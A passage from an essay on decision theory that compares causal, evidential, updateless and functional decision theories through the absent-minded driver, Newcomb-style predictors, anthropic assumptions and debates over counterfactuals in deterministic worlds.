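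Demski's second reason was that the betting argument faults CDT for inconsistency over time, but CDT and EDT are both inconsistent in this way in counterfactual mugging. For instance, an EDT agent that learned of Omega's offer before the toss would pay $1,000 for a device that forced it to hand over the $100 after tails. However the coin landed, it would end up $1,000 poorer than an agent that would have handed over the $100 without the device. Demski asks why one kind of inconsistency should count against a theory when another does not, and suggests that the argument supports UDT more directly. But the EDT agent changes its mind because it learns how the coin landed, while the buyer in Adversarial Offer gets no such information. Someone who thinks that new information can justify abandoning a plan can therefore accept the betting argument without accepting UDT.

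### Agents with several instances

The representation that Demski preferred in 2019 comes from Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). A memoryless Cartesian environment has a set of states, including a starting state. In each state the agent makes an observation and acts, and its act determines the probabilities of the next state. This continues until the environment reaches a terminal state, which has a utility. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on what it currently observes. Several states may produce the same observation, and the agent then doesn't know which of them it is in. "Cartesian" refers to the sharp separation between the agent and its environment in the model.

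To represent counterfactual mugging this way, suppose that after heads Omega runs a copy of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. If the copy pays, the real agent gets $10,000. An agent that hears "tails" should then think it is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent. Even under CDT, paying is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, because a copy that pays causes the real agent to receive the money. This equals the value of the policy before the toss. The two values match only if the copy cares about the real agent's money, which is guaranteed in the model because utilities are attached to how the whole process ends.

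An agent may make the same observation more often in some histories than in others. It then needs a rule for dividing its confidence among its possible instances, and there are two main candidates.

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the version used here, starts from the ordinary probability of each history in which the observation occurs, and divides that probability equally among the instances that make the observation.
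- The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the probability of being in a state proportional to the number of times the agent can expect to be in it. Histories with more instances therefore get more weight.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, SSA gives the halfers' answer and SIA gives the thirders'.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the problem that best shows how these assumptions interact with CDT and EDT. A driver gets home, which is worth 4, if he leaves the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and at the second he won't remember whether he has passed the first. Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, argues that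 the puzzle is about alternatives that the agent can't tell apart, which would explain why it also fits agents that may be simulations.

If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep going and spend the night at the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he may reason that since he is going to continue at both exits, he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing unexpected, since he knew he would reach an exit.

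Now let him continue with probability p at each exit, making a separate random draw each time. His expected payoff, calculated before he sets out, is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

EDT with SSA recommends the same policy at the exits. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, and that history contains one instance of him. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². Each of these histories contains two instances, so SSA gives each instance half of the history's probability. EDT treats a choice of p as evidence that he uses the same p at both exits, so the expected payoff is

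(1 − p) · 0 + 2 · [p(1 − p)/2] · 4 + 2 · [p²/2] · 1 = 4p − 3p².

SSA divides the probability of each longer history by two, and adding up that history's two instances multiplies it by two again. Caspar Oesterheld showed in a comment on Taylor's essay that this cancellation holds in general. For any one observation, if the policy for every other observation is held fixed, EDT with SSA chooses whatever is best as judged in advance.

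CDT with SIA gets to 2/3 differently. Suppose that the driver expects to continue with probability p. He is certain to reach the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so SIA gives them probabilities 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). CDT treats his choice now as affecting only the exit in front of him, so that continuing at the first exit is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The values of his two acts are then

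cdt(exit) = 4p / (1 + p)

cdt(continue) = (4 − 3p + p) / (1 + p) = (4 − 2p) / (1 + p).

These are equal only when p = 2/3. Below that value he would rather continue, and above it he would rather exit.

| Pairing | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with SSA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with SIA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 |

EDT with SIA counts the longer trips twice, because SIA gives them extra weight and EDT supposes that the driver acts the same way at both exits. CDT with SSA makes neither adjustment. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz argues that all four combinations have interestingly different solutions. Even the two that give the driver the same policy do so for different reasons. EDT with SSA ranks 2/3 above every other probability, while CDT with SIA merely ranks exiting and continuing as equally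 good once he expects to use 2/3.

Demski took these results to mean that the right way to assign such probabilities depends on whether one prefers CDT or EDT. This has the strange consequence that two drivers with the same evidence and policy would disagree about how likely they are to be at the first exit (60% under SIA and 67% under SSA) because they use different decision theories. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that in additive games a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the payoff expected in advance, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. He does not think this necessarily settles whose beliefs are right.

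Wei Dai raises a simpler possibility in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). At each exit, the driver could remember or recalculate his original plan and carry it out, as UDT recommends, without estimating the probability that he is at the first one. Wei Dai acknowledges in the comments that this is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

### Why the three theories are not equal

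The essay's title, *CDT=EDT=UDT*, is short for the claim that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA, and the original version of UDT are equivalent. Taylor had proved only one direction of one part of this. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, every policy that is best in advance is also one that CDT with SIA permits. Her proof asks what happens if the agent becomes slightly more likely to take one act and less likely to take another after some observation. For the driver, becoming more likely to continue changes the expected payoff at the rate

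1 · [(4 − 3p) − 0] + p · [1 − 4] = 4 − 6p.

The terms in brackets are the gains from continuing at each exit, and their weights are the expected numbers of visits, which SIA also uses. If CDT with SIA preferred a different act, a small shift towards that act would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been the best. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a similar result in 1997.

The converse fails, because a policy that no small change would improve may still be much worse than another policy. In Wei Dai's version of the driver's problem, the payoffs are 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. The best policy is always to continue, which gets 2. But suppose the driver expects always to exit. He is then certain that he is at the first exit, where leaving gets him 1. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the second exit and get 0. Under CDT with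 SIA, he therefore exits and gets 1.

With these payoffs, CDT with SIA values exiting at 1/(1 + p) and continuing at 4p/(1 + p). These values are equal at p = 1/4, so it also permits continuing with that probability. That policy averages 1 − p + 2p² = 0.875, the lowest payoff any policy can give him. EDT with SSA supposes that he does the same thing at both exits, so it recommends always continuing and avoids both mistakes.

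EDT with SSA can also get stuck when the instances make different observations. Suppose an agent sees a red light and later a green one, and presses button 1 or button 2 each time. Its payoff is 1 if it presses button 1 both times, 2 if button 2 both times, and 0 otherwise. If its policy is always to press button 1, it expects to lose by switching on either light, because EDT with SSA holds fixed what it does on seeing the other light. An agent using the original version of UDT may avoid getting stuck by taking into account that its responses to the two lights are logically correlated.

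That recognition would not help if the agent got a reward only for pressing different buttons. Wei Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best overall policy, but he then found an apparent counterexample, which he describes in a passage that *UDT1.01* quotes. His revised theory, UDT1.1, compares whole policies explicitly. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at its input. It then returns the output that the best mapping assigns to that input, for instance button 1 if the input is red and button 2 if it is green.

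Wei Dai concluded that the three theories should be ranked by how well they coordinate an agent's instances. CDT with SIA can fail to coordinate even instances that make the same observation. EDT with SSA coordinates those instances, but not ones that make different observations. The original UDT can probably coordinate some instances that make different observations too. Demski accepted the correction and added it to his essay.

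The success of EDT with SSA is also less informative than it looks. Wei Dai pointed out that splitting a history's probability among its instances and then adding the pieces back together changes nothing. Oesterheld agreed that the step is mathematically pointless, and said its only purpose was to produce a version of EDT with beliefs about which instance the agent is. The calculation is therefore better evidence that an updateless choice can be written in evidential form than that EDT reaches the same answer independently.

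### Predictors that do not run copies

Taylor's model requires a predictor to run copies of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the method extends to other predictors. For example, a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves exactly like one who tosses a coin, simulates the agent after tails, and fills the opaque box at random after heads. SIA gives the agent a one-third chance of being the simulation. CDT then favours taking one box by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,700.

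Other kinds of dependence need more simulations. In one case, an agent that cooperates with probability p believes that its twin will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ on each of two occasions. The twin would do so if it ran three simulations of the agent each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulations and one real agent, so the agent gives itself a one-in-seven chance of being real.

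Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make CDT permit the policy that is best in advance whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If the behaviour jumps, there are cases in which no reasonable assignment of such beliefs makes CDT permit that policy. Their results, like Taylor's, show only that CDT permits the best policy, and it may also permit worse ones. They also require the agent to think it might be part of a prediction even when nobody is simulating it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as it does. This is easier to accept for a predictor who runs the agent's program than for one who has only studied its past behaviour.

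### What Demski kept

Demski hoped that the new framework would show how an agent could learn to be updateless. UDT needs a fixed prior from which to choose a policy, but a logical inductor keeps revising its beliefs as it runs, and no stage is obviously the right one to use as the prior. He had spent much of his effort trying to make logical uncertainty fixed enough for UDT, and now thought this would probably fail. He wanted instead to find out how an agent could learn which observations to take seriously and what to expect if a simulation were deceiving it. He also asked whether one could represent memoryless Cartesian environments as Bayes networks so that the 2017 theorem applied, which would have reconciled the two approaches. He answers neither question in the essay.

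He later added a note saying he no longer endorsed the essay's proposed direction, though he still endorsed most of its specific observations and would be excited if someone made a similar approach work. In 2021 he again treated updatelessness separately from counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions counterfactual mugging only to say that none of the proposals it considers will handle such problems.

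## Whether agreement would show that there is only one counterfactual

By 2021, Demski no longer thought that there was only one notion of counterfactual. His 2017 argument for that view doesn't depend on whether agents choose acts or whole policies, so we can test it separately. The argument has three premises.

1. For an agent that knows itself well enough, CDT and EDT assign the same value to every act.
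2. CDT and EDT are the only serious candidates for working out what would follow from an act.
3. If all the serious candidates give the same answers, there is nothing left to choose between.

The conclusion is uniqueness, the claim that only one way of constructing counterfactuals is correct.

### Two ways of closing the gap

The arguments for agreement seem to move the two theories in opposite directions. An agent that knows its mixed strategy will take both of Newcomb's boxes under either theory, so self-knowledge moves EDT towards CDT. The betting argument moves CDT towards EDT, because it requires a CDT agent to value one-boxing as highly as EDT does when the predictor foresees the agent's choice.

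The two arguments are compatible because they apply in different circumstances. For any act a, the theories differ by

edt(a) − cdt(a) = Σ [P(k | A=a) − P(k)] · E(U | A=a, k).

Self-knowledge closes this gap by changing the agent's beliefs until P(k | A=a) equals P(k). This works only if the agent can learn whatever connects its act to the background. If the predictor knows something about the act that the agent can't learn before choosing, the act remains evidence about the boxes. The gap then closes only if the agent changes its counterfactuals, replacing P(k) with other weights.

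Suppose an agent knows that it is equally likely to take one box or both. It may face a predictor who knows less than, as much as, or more than it does about its act. If the predictor knows less or as much, she fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the chance she gives to one-boxing. If she knows more, she fills it when she foresees one-boxing.

| What the predictor knows about the act | EDT's values for one box and both | CDT's values for one box and both | Better act if the values must match |
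|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the agent: 60% of people its age take one box | $600,000 and $601,000 | $600,000 and $601,000 | Both boxes |
| As much: the agent's chance of taking one box is 50% | $500,000 and $501,000 | $500,000 and $501,000 | Both boxes |
| More: which act the agent will take, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 and $11,000 | $500,000 and $501,000 | One box |

In the bottom row, CDT and EDT disagree as they stand. According to the betting argument, the agent should give up CDT's values. This would remove one candidate counterfactual rather than show that the candidates coincide. Only one might then remain, but that result would depend on the betting argument's assumptions, including that the agent might perform either act.

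A predictor may also know much less than the agent but have one clue the agent lacks. Neal argues that we could build such predictors with present technology, using ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices, and that they would be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. He thinks taking both boxes is clearly right in these cases. He also thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, participants could not tell whether they were the simulation, and CDT would also recommend one box.

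Neal's statistical predictor is a difficult case for the claim that the theories agree. Introspection may not reveal the pattern she uses, and under the betting argument a CDT agent would give up $1,000 because of a slight statistical edge. Self-examination may also fail in Death in Damascus. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Huttegger's account of deliberation can't reconcile the two theories without further, questionable assumptions, particularly in that problem.

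### Logical counterfactuals as a third candidate

FDT can disagree with CDT and EDT even where those two agree exactly. When twins draw their acts separately from the same known mixed strategy, CDT and EDT both recommend defecting. An FDT agent instead considers what would happen if the algorithm both twins run had a different output. If that output is the mixed strategy, "always cooperate" is worth $1,000,000 and "always defect" is worth $1,000, so FDT recommends cooperating.

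Schwarz gives a stranger example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone who values existing very highly is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that a child would make their life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. CDT recommends not having the child, and so does EDT, because the person already knows that they exist. FDT recommends having it, because if FDT advised against children, the person would probably never have been born. This disagreement arises partly because FDT does not take the person's existence as given, a complication absent from the twins' case.

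A defender of uniqueness could reply that logical counterfactuals are not a serious candidate, and Schwarz offers some support for this. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT's function had a different output, the opaque box would be both full and empty. The supposition also conflicts with the laws of probability, because an agent that remains certain of basic arithmetic should be certain of what arithmetic implies, including that the function does not have the supposed output. Finally, it is unclear whether the agent may hold fixed what the function outputs in other decision problems. If it may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another situation.

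These objections show that FDT lacks a satisfactory account of its central supposition, as Yudkowsky and Soares largely admit, but they don't show that nobody could provide one. As another candidate, Schwarz himself suggests that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is false but not impossible.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT belongs to CDT even in the broad sense. Suppose an FDT agent refuses to pay blackmailers because a good predictor would then not threaten it. In the situation it imagines, nobody threatens it, so it never actually refuses. It is evaluating a fact about its algorithm rather than the act of refusing.

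### What to hold fixed in a deterministic world

Even the physical construction comes in more than one version. Under CDT, the agent holds fixed everything its act does not cause. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe together determine everything that happens. If they imply that the agent takes act a, it must give up at least one of them to suppose consistently that it takes a different act b.

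Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* describes two standard ways of dealing with this. David Lewis keeps almost all of the past and allows a "miracle", a small violation of the actual laws shortly before the act. Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ all the way back to the initial conditions. The choice makes little difference in everyday decisions, where tiny miracles and tiny changes to the early universe don't matter.

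It does matter in two bets that Gallow adapts from Ahmed. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever violates them. In the first problem, bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, while bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. The second problem has the same payoffs, but they depend on whether the initial conditions were c, and the agent is certain that they were. Bet a seems the obvious choice in both problems. EDT also recommends bet a, which has an expected value of $10, compared with $1 for bet b.

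On Lewis's version, an agent that expects to choose bet a in the first problem thinks that choosing bet b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If it expects to choose bet b, it thinks that b will pay $1 and that choosing bet a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Either way, bet b looks better by $1. Dorr's version leads to the same mistake in the second problem.

| Construction | Bet on a miracle | Bet on the past |
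|---|---|---|
| Keep the past, allow a miracle (Lewis) | b | a |
| Keep the laws, change the past (Dorr) | a | b |
| Condition on the act (EDT) | a | a |

More self-knowledge doesn't help, because bet b looks $1 better no matter how sure the agent is of its choice. We also can't use the betting argument to choose between the two versions of the physical construction, since neither matches the conditional expectations in both problems.

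Gallow proposes evaluating each counterfactual in a small causal model whose variables can take every combination of values. One model contains the agent's choice, whether there is a miracle, and the payoff. The choice does not influence whether there is a miracle, so changing the choice to b leaves the laws intact, and b pays $1. A similar model gives the same result for the initial conditions. CDT then recommends bet a in both problems, and it still recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

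This view requires giving up a natural rule of reasoning called agglomeration. According to Gallow, if the agent had chosen b, the laws would still have held and the initial conditions would have been the same, but we may not infer that both would have been true together. No correct model can contain all of the laws, the initial conditions and the choice, because the laws and initial conditions determine the choice.

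Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. In one, an agent is offered two deals. The first pays if the laws hold, and the second pays if the initial conditions were c. Gallow's theory recommends accepting each, but it has no model for a single deal that combines them and gives no advice about it. It is hard to see why combining two good deals should make it unclear whether to accept.

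Schwarz also objects that the answers depend on how we describe the laws. Suppose the laws have a general form that leaves one number open. With the true number, the initial conditions lead to a history in which some past event happened and the agent doesn't bet against it. With some other number, the event never happened and the agent does bet against it. A model that mentions only the general form allows every combination of values, so it seems to meet Gallow's conditions. It implies that if the agent had bet against the event, the event would never have happened. In the comments, Gallow allows that there may be a limit on how unnatural a variable can be. Such a limit might exclude this model, but we would still have to say which variables are natural enough.

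### A proof against every version of CDT

Adam Elga turned Ahmed's cases into a proof that seems to apply however CDT constructs its counterfactuals. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) presents the proof and replies to it. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics in which the agent is very confident. In the first problem, act 1 wins a prize if D is true and act 2 wins the same prize if D is false, so the agent should choose act 1. In the second problem, let H be the claim that the initial conditions were ones that lead to act 1 if D is true. The agent gets a million dollars if H is true, whichever act it chooses, and act 2 adds a small bonus. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, so CDT should recommend act 2.

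Let P₁ and P₂ be the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it does act 1 and act 2. To prefer act 1 in the first problem, it needs P₁(D) > P₂(not D). To prefer act 2 in the second problem, however small the bonus, it needs P₂(H) ≥ P₁(H). The agent also knows that if D is true, it does act 1 exactly when H is true. If it retains this knowledge under both suppositions, then

P₂(not D) ≥ P₂(H) ≥ P₁(H) ≥ P₁(D) > P₂(not D),

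which is a contradiction.

Fusco replies that the agent's probabilities need not be the same in both problems, because they change as it deliberates. She imagines an agent that is 75% confident it will stay in Hoboken rather than take the bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left either $10 in Hoboken, having predicted that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus, having predicted that it would go. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. The agent therefore becomes more confident that it will stay, which makes staying look better still, until it is certain it will stay.

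In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she expected it to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is better by $5 whatever the agent believes, so the agent becomes certain that it will go. It starts with the same beliefs in both problems but has different beliefs when it makes its final choices. Elga's inequalities would refute CDT only if the same probabilities had to support both choices. If the agent faces both problems at once, the prizes combine into a new problem in which neither act dominates, so CDT does not require either.

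This is a good reply for a version of CDT that includes deliberation, but it doesn't settle whether to change the past or the laws when supposing an act. It also makes CDT's advice depend more heavily on the agent's initial beliefs about what it will do.

### The same number with a different meaning

Even if CDT and EDT were the only candidates and always agreed in value, "if the agent did this" might not mean the same thing in both. Two suppositions can give an act the same expected utility but differ on what would happen. If one implies a certain payoff of 5 and the other an even chance of 0 or 10, the act's expected utility is 5 on both. A bookmaker who took separate bets on each outcome could presumably exploit that difference too. Even if CDT and EDT agreed on every probability, they would still differ on why those probabilities are right.

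For example, the two theories agree on the value of each act when the smoker has noticed the craving. An evidentialist would explain that abstaining can't lower the smoker's probability for the lesion because the smoker already knows about the craving. A causal decision theorist would explain that smoking doesn't cause the lesion. If the smoker forgot about the craving, only the causal explanation would still apply.

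Troll Bridge gives a stronger reason to distinguish conditional from counterfactual expectations. Demski's agent can cross safely only because a proof that crossing is disastrous would lower its conditional expectation but not its counterfactual one. If equal values made the two expectations a single notion, the proof would lower both and the agent would not cross. The agent therefore benefits from a difference between two expectations that are always equal in practice. This seems a decisive objection to inferring from equal values that there is only one counterfactual, at least if we accept Demski's solution to Troll Bridge.

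### Where the choice reappears

An agent may also have to make choices elsewhere to get the two theories to agree. In one online discussion, a participant asked whether EDT, "logical EDT" and "logical CDT" differ once we account for the tickle defence. Logical EDT is EDT with a model of the world that includes uncertainty about logical facts, such as what the agent's algorithm will output. Logical CDT also treats some of these facts as upstream of others. The participant had tried and failed to construct a case that separated logical EDT from logical CDT. That is weak evidence that no such case exists, and Troll Bridge seems to be one if the agent's counterfactuals need not follow from what it can prove.

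Another participant described an agent that reaches a conclusion using EDT but sometimes ignores it and acts on impulse. The impulse might be correlated with anything, even the laws of physics. This participant thought the agent should regard itself as choosing its conclusion, not its final act.

In the example of the lesion that overrides one in ten decisions to abstain, whether EDT and CDT agree depends on which node we treat as the decision. When the agent evaluates its final acts, EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. When it instead evaluates its conclusions, which come earlier and are independent of the lesion, the chance of the lesion is 20% either way. Both theories then value concluding to smoke at −10 and concluding to abstain at −19.8, so both recommend concluding to smoke.

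Ranking strategies instead of acts can also make the theories disagree where they would otherwise agree, as it does against a Newcomb predictor who knows only the agent's mixed strategy. So no general rule about whether to rank acts or strategies makes the theories agree in both problems.

Agents can also differ in their initial beliefs. In Fusco's first problem, going to Secaucus looks better than staying if the agent begins more than 40% confident that it will go. An agent that begins at 45% ends up with $15, while one that begins at 35% ends up with $10. Each becomes certain of an act that looks best given its final beliefs. Fusco would prefer a form of CDT that lets the second agent pass through beliefs with a lower expected utility to reach the $15. Agreement between CDT and EDT about the value of acts within each equilibrium does not provide this rule for selecting between equilibria.

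A defender of uniqueness could reply that initial beliefs and equilibria are not counterfactuals, so freedom in them doesn't count against uniqueness. This is reasonable for initial beliefs but less convincing for the choice of node, because constructing a counterfactual mostly involves deciding which event to vary and what to hold fixed.

### Price's view that agreement is no accident

If the theories agree for self-knowing agents, we can still ask why. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that causation is partly defined by its role in deliberation. He proposes that B depends causally on A if an expert would treat A as evidence about B when working out, from the agent's standpoint, the value of bringing about A.

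Price compares this with Lewis's account of chance, which defines chance partly by how it should guide belief. Lewis held that people should match their confidence to known chances unless they have something like a crystal ball. Suppose a bet on heads pays $100 and a bet on tails pays $50. The coin is fair, but a reliable informant says it lands tails 99% of the times you bet. A bet on tails is then worth $49.50 and a bet on heads $1, so it seems you should bet on tails.

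But if you may also decline to bet, the informant's news is conditional on your act. Under Lewis's CDT you should ignore such news, so heads is worth $50 and tails $25. Price finds it implausible that being allowed to refuse a free bet should reverse the choice. He thinks Lewis should have tied causation to rational deliberation as closely as he tied chance to rational belief.

On this view, CDT and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem if the prediction really depends evidentially on the choice from the agent's standpoint. The contents of the box then count as an effect of the choice, and both theories recommend taking one box. Price tests for this dependence by imagining that people are randomly assigned to take one box or both. If the predictor is a seer who foresees even random assignments, those assigned to take one box will still become rich. A more realistic predictor would fail this test.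 The smoking lesion would also fail, because people assigned not to smoke would be no less likely to have the lesion.

Price needs a reason why deliberation should resemble a random assignment. He appeals to the idea that "deliberation crowds out prediction", a phrase he borrows from Rabinowicz, who opposes the view. If an agent could know in advance about something correlated with its act, it could choose to break the correlation. So while deliberating, it can't treat its act as correlated with anything it could find out before deciding. If a correlation with something undiscoverable remains, Price counts it as causal.

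LICDT performs much the same test when it explores, so XOR Blackmail is a problem for Price's definition too. Suppose we randomly told people who had received the letter whether to pay, and the researcher had foreseen our instructions. Everyone told to refuse would suffer the disaster, and everyone told to pay would avoid it. By Price's definition, refusing causes the disaster, even though being disposed to refuse does not make disasters more common. This conclusion made Demski doubt his own thesis.

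Price allows that people may prefer to keep the ordinary notion of causation. He argues that rational choice should then follow the evidence in the unusual cases where causation and evidence diverge. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (2018), Price and Liu argue that the possibility of such unusual causal facts in Newcomb's problem creates a dilemma for causal decision theorists. If the two decision theories agree because of how causation is defined, their agreement can't be independent evidence that two different notions have converged.

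### Kment's partial agreement, and coincidence

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that each theory is right under different conditions. His rule is to hold fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and then to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all those facts.

If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine its choice, an act is compatible with them only if they determine that the agent will do it. Assuming compatibility then amounts to conditioning on the act, as in EDT. If the agent is certain that they leave its choice open, every act is compatible with them. The assumption adds no news and the rule gives the same values as CDT. An agent that is unsure should use a weighted average:

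U(a) = w · edt(a | determined) + (1 − w) · cdt(a | not determined),

where w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine the choice, given that they are compatible with a.

With the usual prizes, this rule recommends taking one box even when the agent thinks the unaffected facts probably don't determine its choice. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not those facts determine its choice. It should then take one box if it gives more than about a 0.2% probability to the facts determining its choice. The threshold is this low because the possible gain under EDT is so much larger than the extra $1,000 from the second box.

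Kment's rule shows that there could be only one counterfactual even if CDT and EDT disagreed. It uses a single method of supposing an act, which matches EDT for some agents and CDT for others. But the rule already needs a distinction between facts that the decision affects and facts it doesn't, so it can't reduce counterfactuals to conditional probability in the way Demski hoped. Kment leaves other counterexamples to CDT, including Egan's, for later work.

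A causal decision theorist can regard agreement as a coincidence that arises in ideal cases. Conditional probabilities normally reflect both what an act causes and what it indicates. On this view, self-knowledge removes the misleading part, so EDT gives the right answer without explaining why it is right. Lewis could therefore concede much of the tickle defence and still insist on CDT for agents who know themselves less well. This view explains the top two rows of the table of predictors at least as well as Price's does. It explains less about bets on the laws and the past, where the usual versions of CDT need repair even for agents that know exactly what they will do.

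All three views are compatible with causal and evidential decision theory agreeing when the predictor knows no more than the agent's mixed strategy, so this agreement doesn't favor any of the views. They differ when the predictor foresees the result of the draw. A traditional causal decision theorist still takes both boxes, Price recommends taking one if the predictor would foresee even a random assignment, and Kment's answer depends on whether the agent thinks the unaffected facts determine its choice.
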